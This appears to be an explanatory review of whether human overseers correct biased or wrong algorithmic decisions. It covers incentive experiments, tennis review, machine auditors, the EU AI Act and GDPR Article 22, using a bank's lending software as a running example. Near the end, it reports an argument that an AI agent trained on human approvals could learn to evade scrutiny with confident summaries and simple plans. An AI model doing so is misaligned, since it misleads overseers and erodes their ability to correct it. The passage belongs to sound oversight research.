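A bank could try the method on its lending officers by showing them their own past refusals as the output of a model. This would be close to the truth, since the bank's software was trained on those refusals. Officers on a flat salary might then notice how often applicants from one district were refused, and those with a bonus at stake might notice too but not want to change anything.

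People can also notice when an algorithm discriminates. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a 2024 hiring experiment, participants changed an algorithm's ratings of applicants more when it was biased against some of them than when it was unbiased, and they were less satisfied with the final selection. Their changes did not necessarily make the result fair, but unlike most participants in the University of Washington's experiment, they did not simply reproduce the bias.

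### Remedies and what they can fix

To correct a machine's wrong decision, people must notice that it is wrong, want to correct it and have the power to do so. Each remedy below mainly helps with one of these requirements, and researchers have tested most of the remedies only on errors.

| Remedy | Requirement it addresses | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for independent judgment | Wanting | Errors |
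| Make corrections less work | Power | Errors |
| Make overseers answerable | Wanting | Errors |
| Have them judge before seeing the output | Noticing | Errors |
| Give them other information | Noticing | Errors and a racial disparity, without random assignment |

#### Paying for independent judgment

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from the idea that checking a machine takes effort. In their model, a correct decision earns the overseer a reward γ and a wrong one costs a penalty β. Working out the answer independently costs effort λ. If the machine is right with probability *P*(AI) and the overseer with probability *P*(H), a rational overseer accepts the machine's answer whenever:

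*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose the reward is 4 pence, the penalty 2 pence and the effort worth 0.6 pence. An overseer who would be right 80% of the time then accepts any machine that is right at least 70% of the time. This overseer defers to a worse judge because checking isn't worth the trouble. A bonus θ for each correct answer that the overseer works out alone changes the rule to:

*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) + (θ*P*(H) − λ) / (γ + β)

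If θ equals λ / *P*(H), which is 0.75 pence in the example, the last term disappears, and the overseer accepts the machine's answer only if the machine is at least as likely to be right.

To test this, Holstein and colleagues had 180 people identify blurred images, either by accepting an AI's suggestion or by answering themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence, plus a 3 pence bonus if they had answered themselves. A third also earned 3 pence, but could get a 6 pence bonus only on images where the AI was unsure.

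| Payment | Accepted the AI's suggestion | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

The bonuses made people accept far fewer suggestions but barely changed their accuracy. Participants in the second group chose to answer for themselves and then entered the AI's answer in 45% of cases, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some may have agreed with the AI, but others admitted they did it for the money.

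The targeted bonus worked better, raising accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on images that people usually identify better than the AI. But participants found the task more demanding and completed fewer images. They also rejected more suggestions on images where the AI was more accurate than people.

These participants never earned more by leaving an error in place. The model can be extended to cover this. Suppose an overseer is certain that the machine is wrong but would gain an amount *g* by letting its decision stand. By the same reasoning, the overseer corrects it only if:

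γ + β + θ > λ + *g*

A lending officer who would lose €30 of a yearly bonus by approving a wrongly rejected applicant won't do it for a reward of a few euros, at least if they care only about money. The bank would have to offer more than €30 for the correction or stop cutting the bonus when the officer makes one.

#### Making corrections less work

In a larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) also found that a bonus had no meaningful effect on people's work. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and put in some errors. Half of the participants could earn an extra £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%.

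One likely reason is that some errors were too hard to find. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. More money can't help someone who doesn't know those rules. The bonus was also small, and most people had little chance of winning it.

Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. This small amount of extra work led people to make fewer corrections and miss more errors. But they also changed fewer figures that were already correct, so their overall accuracy was no worse.

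Beck and colleagues found that participants who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors but also rejected more correct figures. The researchers had measured these attitudes beforehand, but the result is still a correlation, so making people more sceptical might not make them more careful. Ikeda, by contrast, found that people's susceptibility to ChatGPT's advice was unrelated to their trust in AI.

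#### Making overseers answerable

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Skitka and others on aircraft cockpits, in which being accountable to other people reduced automation bias. The errors in that study were technical, and nobody had a reason to want them.

Asking for reasons only when someone overrides the machine can discourage people from overriding it, and this may have happened at the Allegheny hotline. Supervisors there had to document why they dropped a mandatory investigation, but not why they followed the tool's recommendation. Staff showed their slight tendency to follow the tool on calls where an investigation was mandatory. The need for a supervisor's approval may have caused this, although these high-risk calls also differ from others in many ways.

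Who overseers answer to also matters. A lending officer has little reason to overturn a profitable refusal if they answer only to a manager who shares their interest in low defaults. Answering to an outsider without that interest might make the officer more careful, but the cockpit research can't show whether that would outweigh the effect of a bonus.

#### Judging before seeing the output

Overseers can be asked to make their own decision before they see the machine's recommendation, so that they can't start from its answer. Fogliato and colleagues, citing studies from 2021 and 2022, describe the results of this approach as mixed.

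Allegheny's caseworkers gathered information and made their own recommendation before they ran the tool. The supervisor, who made the final decision, then saw both the recommendation and the score. This order may have helped staff keep their own view of a case. But no comparison group saw the score first, so nobody can tell how much difference the order made.

Neither the hotline nor the experiments on errors tested whether deciding first, with no chance to change the decision later, also makes exploiting harder.

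#### Giving overseers other information

The hotline provides the best evidence that having information the machine lacks helps people correct it. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, by contrast, overseers had no information that the algorithm lacked. But the hotline staff also had more experience and more time, and their decisions mattered more to the people affected. No one randomly assigned some of the staff to work without the county's records, so it is uncertain how much the records helped.

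More information may also bring in more bias. A lending officer who meets an applicant can learn about a new job that the software missed, but may also react to the applicant's accent. Before the tool was introduced, the hotline staff had the caller's account and the family's full records, but they still investigated Black families more often than white families with the same risk score.

### What the successes have in common

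In the successful cases, people had some way to see that the machine was wrong. The hotline staff had their own information, and the participants who saw their own ratings under an algorithm's name could recognise a bias once they no longer had to defend it. With the targeted bonus, the AI's low confidence showed people which decisions to check. In these cases, people could also change the decision themselves, usually without much effort.

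Only part of this rests on experiments. Celiktutan and colleagues showed that people correct more of their own bias when an algorithm is named as the source of the decisions, and Holstein and colleagues showed that a well-placed bonus can improve decisions. The evidence that separate records, long experience, discussion with colleagues and scepticism towards AI help comes from correlations, or from explanations that researchers offered after the fact.

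None of these people earned more by letting a wrong decision stand. The hotline staff did not even have to carry out the investigations they ordered, because other caseworkers did that work. Their example supports giving overseers good information and the freedom to disagree, but it can't show that a lending officer with both would give up a bonus to approve an applicant.

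## Does it work better when the machine corrects the human?

A machine doesn't receive a bonus, so it gains nothing by leaving an unethical but profitable decision in place. That makes reversing the roles attractive. Krügel and colleagues recommended doing so after finding that people asked for similar amounts whether a machine or a person could restrain them. At the bank, the lending officer would decide each application and software would check the decision.

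The effect of the check depends on what the software can do. It may be able to override the officer's decision, for example by turning a refusal into an approval. It may only detect and report a wrong, so that the bank can penalise the officer. Or it may only warn the officer, who can still refuse the applicant.

When a machine's decision is binding, it can improve the outcome without improving anyone's conduct. In the power-to-take game, players whose requests the machine cut received less but were no less greedy than before. If software overturns a loan officer's biased refusals, the officer may still ask the same applicants for extra documents or discourage them from applying. The officer's motives may not matter much to an applicant who gets the loan. But reports and warnings help the applicant only if they change what the officer does.

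### Umpires under automated review

People who know that a machine can overrule them might take less care. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect among professional tennis umpires, who have worked under automated review at many tournaments since 2006. The review system, Hawk-Eye, uses six to ten cameras to reconstruct where a ball landed, and its maker reports an average error of 3.6 mm. Umpires make their calls without seeing its result. If a player challenges a call and Hawk-Eye contradicts the umpire, the call is reversed and a screen shows the mistake to the whole stadium.

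Hawk-Eye had recorded balls at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could count umpires' mistakes with and without review. They compared 109 men's singles matches without review and 589 with it, from 2005 to 2009. The table shows mistakes per 100 balls that landed within 100 mm of a line.

| Mistake | Without review | With review, first call | With review, after challenges |
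|---|---|---|---|
| Called "in" when the ball was out | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Called "out" when the ball was in | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Total | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

Umpires made slightly fewer mistakes when their calls could be reviewed, even before any challenge. After adjustment for differences between shots and matches, the drop was 1.1 percentage points and not statistically significant. So umpires do not seem to have become careless overall, although their error rate on serves within 20 mm of the line rose by 7.3 percentage points from about 32%.

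The kind of mistake umpires made changed more clearly. Among balls that landed less than 20 mm outside the line, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, while among those less than 20 mm inside it, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points. Almog and colleagues think umpires were avoiding wrong "out" calls because they are more awkward to reverse. When an umpire wrongly calls a ball "in" during a rally, Hawk-Eye's result settles who won the point. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Within matches, umpires also became less likely to repeat the kind of mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed.

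Tournaments did not adopt review at random. When the researchers compared only tournaments they had observed both with and without review, the shift was smaller and no longer significant. Umpires also gain nothing from a wrong call. The study can't show whether they would have reacted differently to a human reviewer.

A bank could see a similar shift. If its software reviewed only refusals, officers who disliked being overruled might approve more doubtful applicants, including some who could not repay. The bank would not discover this by testing the software on past decisions, because officers made those without expecting it to review them.

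Review also left most of the umpires' mistakes in place. Hawk-Eye corrected only 34% of the wrong "in" calls near the line and 22% of the wrong "out" calls, because players did not challenge the rest. Software that checked a bank's decisions only when applicants complained would probably correct an even smaller share, because players can see roughly where a ball lands, but refused applicants usually can't see how the bank treated other people.

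Even a corrected mistake can do harm, for instance by interrupting a rally that should have continued. Almog and colleagues include this in the average cost of a mistake:

Average cost = (1 − η)*w* + η*k*

Here η is the share of mistakes that the machine corrects, *w* is the cost of an uncorrected mistake and *k* is the cost that remains after a correction. Suppose a bank's wrong refusal costs an applicant €1,000, and the applicant still loses €300 if it is corrected because the correction comes late. If the software corrects half of the wrong refusals, the average cost of a wrong refusal falls from €1,000 to €650, so the corrections prevent only 35% of the harm.

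### Lying to a human or a machine auditor

Tax authorities already use algorithms to detect false reports. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) ran a laboratory experiment with 170 students in Paderborn in December 2023 to test how people behave under such detection. Each student privately drew a card with a number from 1 to 6 and reported the number. One student per session then won €15 for each point reported. The students did not know that 95 of the 100 cards showed a 2, so the researchers could tell fairly precisely how many had lied and by how much.

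An auditor could check the winner's card. The chance of a check was the reported number *r* divided by 10, so high reports attracted more scrutiny. If the true number *a* was lower than the report, a second lottery led to a penalty with probability (*r* − *a*)/*r*. Overall, the chance that a lie led to a penalty was:

(*r*/10) × (*r* − *a*)/*r* = (*r* − *a*)/10

A student who drew a 2 and reported a 6 had a 40% risk of being penalized. They would receive €15 with the penalty and €90 without it, an average of €60, compared with €30 for an honest report. The audit made lying risky but still profitable on average, and the most profitable report was always a 6.

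In some groups the auditor was the experimenter, who drew numbered balls from an urn, and in others it was an algorithm on a computer. Some groups knew the audit rules, while others knew only that a human or a machine would decide whether to check the card and whether to reduce the payment. The rules were the same for everyone.

| Auditor and rules | Honest | Lied, but reported less than 6 | Lied and reported a 6 |
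|---|---|---|---|
| Human, known rules | 52.1% | 35.4% | 12.5% |
| Machine, known rules | 51.2% | 39.0% | 9.7% |
| Human, hidden rules | 60.5% | 18.6% | 20.9% |
| Machine, hidden rules | 42.1% | 10.5% | 47.4% |

The groups did not differ significantly in the share of students who lied, but they did in the size of the lies. When the rules were known, liars added about 2.3 points with a human auditor and 2.4 with a machine. When the rules were hidden, they added 3.1 with a human and 3.7 with a machine.

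Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that when the rules are hidden, people tend to either be honest or lie as much as possible, because they can't work out how much safer a small lie would be. They also suggest that lying to an opaque machine may feel more like gambling than like deceiving someone. Students generally thought that humans made more mistakes than machines, so expecting the machine to miss their lies probably wasn't why they told bigger ones.

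The groups had only 38 to 48 students each, and the difference between the two auditors with hidden rules was barely significant (p = 0.044). The experimenter still checked the card in the machine groups. Since every group faced an audit, the experiment can't show how much either auditor reduced lying.

Organisations often keep their audit rules secret to stop people gaming them. In this experiment secrecy backfired, at least with the machine. If the bank's software reported suspicious refusals to a compliance department, the bank might do better to tell its officers how the software chooses which refusals to report. The bank should also make sure that the penalty outweighs the bonus, since officers who know the rules can work out whether a biased refusal pays.

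### Warnings that come too late

A warning works only if it persuades the person, and in the die-roll experiments advice to be honest had no significant effect. Persuasion is also harder when a machine reviews a person's decision, because the person has already formed a view.

In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) tested the effect of timing with clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show broadcast from 2007 to 2009. In its final round, two contestants each secretly choose to split or steal a prize that averaged more than £13,000. A contestant who steals takes everything if the other splits, but if both steal, neither gets anything. Contestants talked before choosing and almost always said they would split, but 46% stole.

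People who watched these conversations guessed the choice correctly 53.5% of the time. An algorithm was right 65.6% of the time, using the contestants' facial expressions, voices and words, and details such as their age and the size of the prize. The researchers then had 597 online participants watch 20 clips each and estimate how likely each contestant was to steal. For two of the three groups, the algorithm flagged two contestants as very likely to steal and two as very unlikely to. One of these groups saw each flag before the clip, and the other saw it after watching the clip and thinking about an answer, but before submitting one.

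| Flag | Estimated chance of stealing, "very unlikely" clips | Estimated chance of stealing, "very likely" clips | Correct guesses, "very likely" clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 43.7% | 40.7% |
| Shown after the clip | 36.3% | 52.5% | 46.9% |
| Shown before the clip | 26.7% | 64.7% | 60.9% |

Flags had a much larger effect when people saw them first. Both groups thought the algorithm was about equally accurate, so a difference in trust doesn't explain this. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. Of the participants who saw the flags afterwards, 40% said they had relied on their own judgment alone, compared with 17% of those who saw them first.

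Asking overseers to judge a case before they see the machine's answer is meant to stop them from deferring to it, but it also makes them slower to accept a justified warning. A bank therefore can't get its officers to both resist the software's errors and accept its corrections just by choosing when to show them its output. Participants in this experiment earned more for accurate guesses, whereas an officer who would lose part of a bonus by heeding a late warning has an extra reason to dismiss it.

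A machine could step in earlier by telling people what it predicts they will do. In the dictator game by Gorny and colleagues, participants who read a prediction of their own gift gave less than those who knew they would not get one. Few participants received the lowest prediction, so they weren't simply following a low prediction. Among people who scored high on a questionnaire about resisting control, seeing a prediction also pushed gifts further below the predicted range.

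In a study by Gorny and colleagues, people who saw their prediction with an "expert's" approval gave almost exactly as much as those who received it directly from the model. The researchers had expected a smaller reaction if a person had approved the model first. The "experts" were three earlier participants who used AI tools at least weekly, and two of them approved the model while one rejected it.

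Nobody told the dictators to give more, so the prediction was not a correction. But the result is a reason to test warnings before relying on them. A message such as "you are likely to refuse this applicant" might provoke the lending officer instead of prompting a second look, and a colleague's approval of the software might not help.

### Whose standard does the machine apply?

The case for letting the machine correct the human depends on the machine's standard being the ethical one. But the bank had an officer check the software's decisions because the software might be unfair. If the same software corrected the officer instead, it could overturn a fair officer's approvals.

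In the power-to-take game, a bad machine corrective was useless but not harmful, because it could reduce what a player took but never increase it. The bank could copy this rule by letting the software turn refusals into approvals but not the reverse. For many decisions, though, neither direction is safe. At a child protection hotline, an unnecessary investigation can harm a family and a missed one can harm a child, so a machine could do damage whether it overruled staff to open an investigation or to prevent one.

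Supporters of the reversal can reply that people can inspect and test a machine's standard before using it. The bank could run its software on 10,000 past applications, run it again with only the addresses changed, and count how many results differ. It can't easily test an officer this way, because the officer might recognise the repeated files or decide more carefully than usual during a test. If the software fails, the bank can change it and repeat the test before the software affects any applicant.

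This reply works best when people agree on what counts as a mistake. In tennis, the ball was either in or out, and Hawk-Eye can measure which. Almog and colleagues contrast this with decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. Whether a judge was wrong to detain someone depends on how one weighs the risk of release against the harm of detention, and nobody can observe what the detained person would have done if released. The judge may also have information that the algorithm lacks, so a disagreement doesn't prove that the judge made a mistake.

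Lending has the same gap, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. The address test avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on knowing who would have repaid. But it shows only that the address makes no difference, so the software could pass and still disadvantage people from the district through another detail, such as the school they attended.

Someone also has to choose the tests and decide what counts as passing. If that person is a manager whose bonus depends on low defaults, having the machine correct the officer only shifts the financial interest from the officer to the manager. The manager may even find it easier to act on that interest, since people in the delegation experiments cheated more when they could set a vague goal than when they had to report the numbers themselves. The bank also can't count on officers to object to a bad standard, since participants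 in the study by Krügel and colleagues followed even an algorithm modelled on criminals.

Even a machine with a good standard will make some wrong corrections. Only 64% of the contestants that the *Golden Balls* algorithm rated as very likely to steal did so, and the rest chose to split. Because the algorithm associated youth with stealing, it would tend to rate honest young contestants as more likely to steal than honest older ones.

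When unfair decisions are rare, software that corrects them can make more wrong corrections than right ones. Suppose 100 of an officer's 1,000 refusals are unfair, and the software overturns 80% of the unfair refusals and 10% of the fair ones. It then overturns 80 unfair refusals and 90 fair ones. The bank could have someone review these corrections, but if the officer does the review, the officer's bonus again influences the result.

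When the machine's decision is binding, people also lose discretion. Moser and colleagues (2021) worry that algorithmic calculation may replace human judgment while people believe they are still in control, and that this could change morality itself, perhaps irreversibly. Their argument is philosophical, so it can't show how likely this is. Umpires in the tennis study were no less accurate overall in the first years of review, which is somewhat reassuring, but they still had to make every call themselves.

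Human discretion is useful when a case doesn't fit the rule. If staff at the Allegheny hotline had been unable to override the machine's scores, they would have had to open a pointless investigation of the child who was already in custody. A narrower limit leaves people more discretion. If the bank's software blocks only refusals that depend on the address, officers can still take into account an applicant's new job or unusual debts.

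## Can laws and organisations rely on human oversight as an ethical safeguard?

Krügel and colleagues wanted machines to correct people, but lawmakers have mostly chosen the opposite for lending, hiring and other sensitive uses of AI. They let a machine recommend or decide and rely on a person to catch its mistakes. A law can give that person the power to step in and can make an employer provide training, but it is harder to make someone want to correct a decision that adds to their bonus.

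### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It distinguishes *providers*, which develop AI systems, from *deployers*, which use them. If the bank bought its lending software, the seller would be the provider and the bank the deployer.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. The European Commission's official online text, *Article 14*, lists five things that overseers must be able to do. Its *Article 26* sets out deployers' duties, which include choosing suitable overseers. The table lists these requirements and what each assumes about the overseer.

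| Duty | Article | What it presumes |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | 14 | Attention: they have time to watch and keep watching |
| They can stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | 14 | Attention: people who know about automation bias can resist it |
| They can interpret its output correctly | 14 | Attention and motive: they look closely even when they may not like the answer |
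| They can disregard, override or reverse its output | 14 | Authority and motive: the employer tolerates overrides, and overseers want to make them |
| They can interrupt it, for example with a stop button | 14 | Authority and motive: they will stop a system that earns money |
| They have the necessary competence, training, authority and support | 26 | Motive: capable people will use their authority to protect others |

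As written, the oversight duties address overseers' authority fairly well but their attention less well, because knowing about a bias does not always help people resist it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals shifted towards a discriminatory system's choices even though the researchers had warned them about it.

Neither article covers what overseers might gain. Article 26 also lets deployers organise their own resources when they implement oversight measures. The bank could therefore train its officers, let them reverse any refusal and still pay them a bonus for keeping defaults low.

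A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face from a camera. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before a deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second reviewer can catch a mistake the first missed, but may not help if both gain from the same answer. In Dana, Weber and Kuang's dictator game, people chose selfishly far more often in pairs than alone.

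The bank doesn't have to comply with these duties yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in employment, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices.

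A system already in use on the relevant date will fall under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private bank that installs its software in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could avoid Article 14 for years. The same regulation softened a separate duty on staff training, so providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

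### When a decision counts as automated

Another EU law, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR, already applies to the bank. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

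A company might try to escape this rule by having an employee confirm whatever the machine recommends. A case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans, made this harder. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret and argued that lenders made the actual decisions.

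In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled against this argument. A German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. Because the score played a determining role, the CJEU held that calculating it was an automated decision. The German court had pointed out that otherwise SCHUFA would owe applicants no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

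In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) read the ruling to mean that a decision remains automated if a person merely accepts the machine's recommendation. Their reading goes a little further than the case, which concerned an outside agency's score rather than a bank's own software, but the reasoning seems to fit both. The UK's version of the GDPR contains a similar, explicit test, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" (*Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

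These tests would catch an officer who approves every refusal without reading it. They would be less likely to catch one who exploits the software selectively. Suppose the software marks 400 applications for refusal, 100 of them from the minority district. The officer reads every file carefully, overturns 120 of the other 300 refusals and lets all 100 from the district stand. Overturning 30% of the refusals looks like meaningful involvement, but for applicants from the district, the software's mark always meant refusal. A court could look at those 100 cases separately if someone brought them to its attention.

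The European Commission has proposed restructuring Article 22 as part of a wider reform. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by the digital rights campaign group EDRi, reported that a draft by member states' governments appeared to drop that change.

### Oversight as a source of fairness

There is also a legal case for human oversight. *Better Together?*, a 2025 article by the legal scholars Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (unrelated to the child protection experiment of the same name), links oversight to fairness in three ways. People can correct a machine's biases and errors. They can answer for its decisions, which a machine can't do because it has no legal personality. And they can bring empathy and a sense of context to a case.

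Corrêa and colleagues illustrate empathy with a teacher who talks to a student with poor marks and learns that the student has a learning disability or cares for younger siblings. The teacher can then offer extra time or a different assessment, whereas a rigid standard would penalise the student for circumstances beyond their control. A lending officer could likewise learn that an applicant missed payments during a stay in hospital.

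The evidence for the first argument is mixed. Staff at the Allegheny hotline kept racial disparities smaller than the tool's scores alone would have produced, but the European professionals added their own preferences to those in the machine's output. Empathy depends on whether the overseer asks about the applicant's circumstances, and an overseer who profits from refusals has a reason not to ask.

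The accountability argument is the most relevant to an overseer with a stake in the decision, because the threat of liability could make a biased refusal less attractive than the bonus. However, the threat works only if somebody is likely to discover the bias. The AI Act also doesn't directly regulate who must compensate the victims.

Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly supports these aims. They criticise how it divides oversight duties between providers and deployers, and note that it has no provisions on organisational oversight or on how long human oversight should last. They also warn that explanations meant to help overseers can make them rely too much on the system. Still, they think regulators can reasonably prefer an imperfect human check to none.

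### Why include a person who corrects little?

A person may be useful for reasons other than correcting the algorithm. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine roles that a human may play in an algorithmic decision. The examples in the table apply them to the bank.

| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias or decisions that don't fit the situation | Approve someone the software wrongly refused |
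| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Halt the software when it starts refusing everyone |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make a decision legitimate | Explain a refusal |
| Dignitary | Respect the dignity of the person affected | Listen to the applicant before deciding |
| Accountability | Take responsibility for the result | Sign the decision and answer for it |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has acted on a concern, or represent human values | Let the bank show that a person took part |
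| Friction | Slow decisions down | Wait a day before sending a refusal |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | Keep the officer employed |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Guide an applicant through the form |

Judging the officer only by the number of corrections would miss other benefits of having one. Even if the officer upholds 99 of every 100 refusals, and all 99 are fair, applicants may still value having someone who listens and explains the decision, and the bank has someone who can stop the software if it breaks down.

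The roles require different things of the officer. An officer who explains a refusal must know the reasons for it, and one who is there to slow decisions down needs an employer who doesn't pay by the number of cases closed. Crootof and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators specify which role they want the person to play. Züger and colleagues, after studying credit lending, suggested adding a role for handling special cases and broadening the resilience role.

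An officer's financial stake affects some of these roles more than others. An officer who earns a bonus for low defaults can still help with forms, and has a strong reason to stop software that approves everyone by mistake. But in the justificatory role, the same officer could do harm by giving respectable reasons for a refusal that the software based on the applicant's address.

Crootof and colleagues warn against the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a human to a system and assume that the person's strengths will make up for the machine's weaknesses. People and machines affect each other, so the combination can fail in ways that neither would alone. Crootof and colleagues propose regulating the whole system instead, and point to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as models.

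### When oversight protects the system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed more than forty government policies and argued that requiring human oversight can make matters worse, because a human reviewer makes a flawed system look acceptable without fixing it. If the system then causes harm, the reviewer takes the blame instead of the institution that chose it.

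Whether a weak overseer is better than none depends on what the institution would otherwise have done. Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses 100 applicants a year and overseers reverse 20 of those refusals. If the bank would have used the software anyway, those 20 people are better off. But if the bank's previous process wrongly refused only 50 a year, and its directors adopted the software because they trusted the overseers to make it safe, then wrong refusals have risen from 50 to 80 and the overseers helped make that increase possible.

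Green proposed moving the burden from the individual to the institution, which Crootof and colleagues summarise as a shift from human to institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify both its use of the algorithm and its proposed form of oversight. The AI Act's requirement that overseers be competent and have authority doesn't go this far, because a deployer could meet it without showing that its overseers correct anything.

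In a related objection, Züger and colleagues argue that overseers should not have to accept liability unless they can influence the decision. Otherwise, a company can avoid the restrictions on automated decisions by adding an employee and then blame that employee when something goes wrong. Findings by Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the public might accept this, since participants gave a person more of the responsibility for a team's mistake when the teammate was an AI.

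### Pressure at work

Züger and colleagues studied what influences the people who take part in real lending decisions. They used desk research, round-table discussions and expert interviews to map the lending process, including the people and software involved, their tasks and their incentives. They collected information and refined the map in three rounds. This method can show where pressure may arise, but unlike an experiment, it can't measure how much that pressure changes decisions.

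They describe a good decision, from a lender's point of view, as one that is at least profitable, legal and unlikely to end in default. They also consider further standards, including non-discrimination. A bank that tracks defaults will notice when an officer approves someone who doesn't repay, but not when an officer refuses someone who would have. Even without a bonus, officers may therefore learn that refusing is safer.

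They also point out that the directors who set a bank's values and the advisers who meet its customers are different people. A board may promise fair lending while an adviser, with too little information, struggles to keep that promise. Automation can widen this gap by hiding steps that an employee used to carry out.

*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), an opinion piece on US policy, describes human review as the default safeguard in the White House's framework for AI and in new state laws. But public agencies often buy AI to save time, and careful review takes time. When managers reward speed and approve of following the system, it becomes reasonable for employees to defer to it. Spatola reports experiments in which systems that gave direct answers led people to rely on them more over time. When those systems later gave wrong guidance,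 people who had come to rely on them were worse at spotting even obvious errors.

### How overseeing can erode the skill it needs

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this problem grows with AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task with little direct human involvement. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer".

In their account, an agent produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than a person can read them, and it repeatedly asks for permission to continue. Users tire of this and start to approve without looking closely. They also practise the underlying task less, so they gradually lose the knowledge needed to recognise mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. As machines take over more routine work, people get less practice for the rare, difficult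 cases in which they are still needed.

Approvals may also change the system's behaviour if developers treat them as signs of success and train the system on them. It could then learn to avoid scrutiny by writing confident summaries and simple plans that tired people accept.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and reports no new experiment. It draws on research into automation, studies of people using AI, and developers' own accounts of losing concentration. Some of this evidence is indirect, such as an early finding of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is asked to authorise. They add that agents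 are improving too quickly for people to catch up. This is plausible, but we don't yet know how fast overseers lose their skills or whether regular practice prevents it.

The training problem can arise even when overseers are alert. If the bank retrains its software on its officers' decisions, every biased refusal that an officer knowingly lets stand is added to the training data as a correct refusal. An officer who exploits the software this year could make it more biased next year, including for colleagues who have no bonus.

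### When the overseer or the employer profits

Most of these rules treat inattention and ignorance as the main dangers. An officer could understand the software, know about automation bias and have full authority to reverse a refusal, yet leave it in place for a bonus. That officer would still fit the description of an overseer in Articles 14 and 26. A regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective if the employer pays overseers not to intervene. The articles would allow this argument, but they don't require a bank to examine its bonuses.

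To address the conflict, Mitchell and colleagues recommend *role separation*, so that the person who oversees a machine's output does not benefit from approving it, and *incentive alignment*, which means removing targets that discourage scrutiny and rewarding good oversight. Role separation is harder with AI agents, because the user who approves an agent's actions is often the person who wants the task done. Someone who asks an agent to find the cheapest supplier has a reason to approve its choice without asking how that supplier keeps its prices low.

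The bank still has a stake in the decision when the officer doesn't. It chooses the overseers, trains them and decides what counts as good work. Even a reviewer on a flat salary may put the bank's interests first, as the professionals interviewed after the Joint Research Centre's experiment did for their employers. The GDPR has a similar weakness, because it gives people a right to human intervention "on the part of the controller", the organisation responsible for the decision. An applicant who contests the bank's refusal may get a careful review, but the reviewer may still work for the bank.

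People outside the bank can provide some protection. The AI Act will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or supports decisions about them. An applicant has a strong motive to challenge a refusal, but sees only one case. Under the 2026 amendment, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents about a system through the authorities that supervise AI, which must get them from the provider or deployer if necessary. These bodies don't share the bank's profits, and they could look for a pattern across many refusals.

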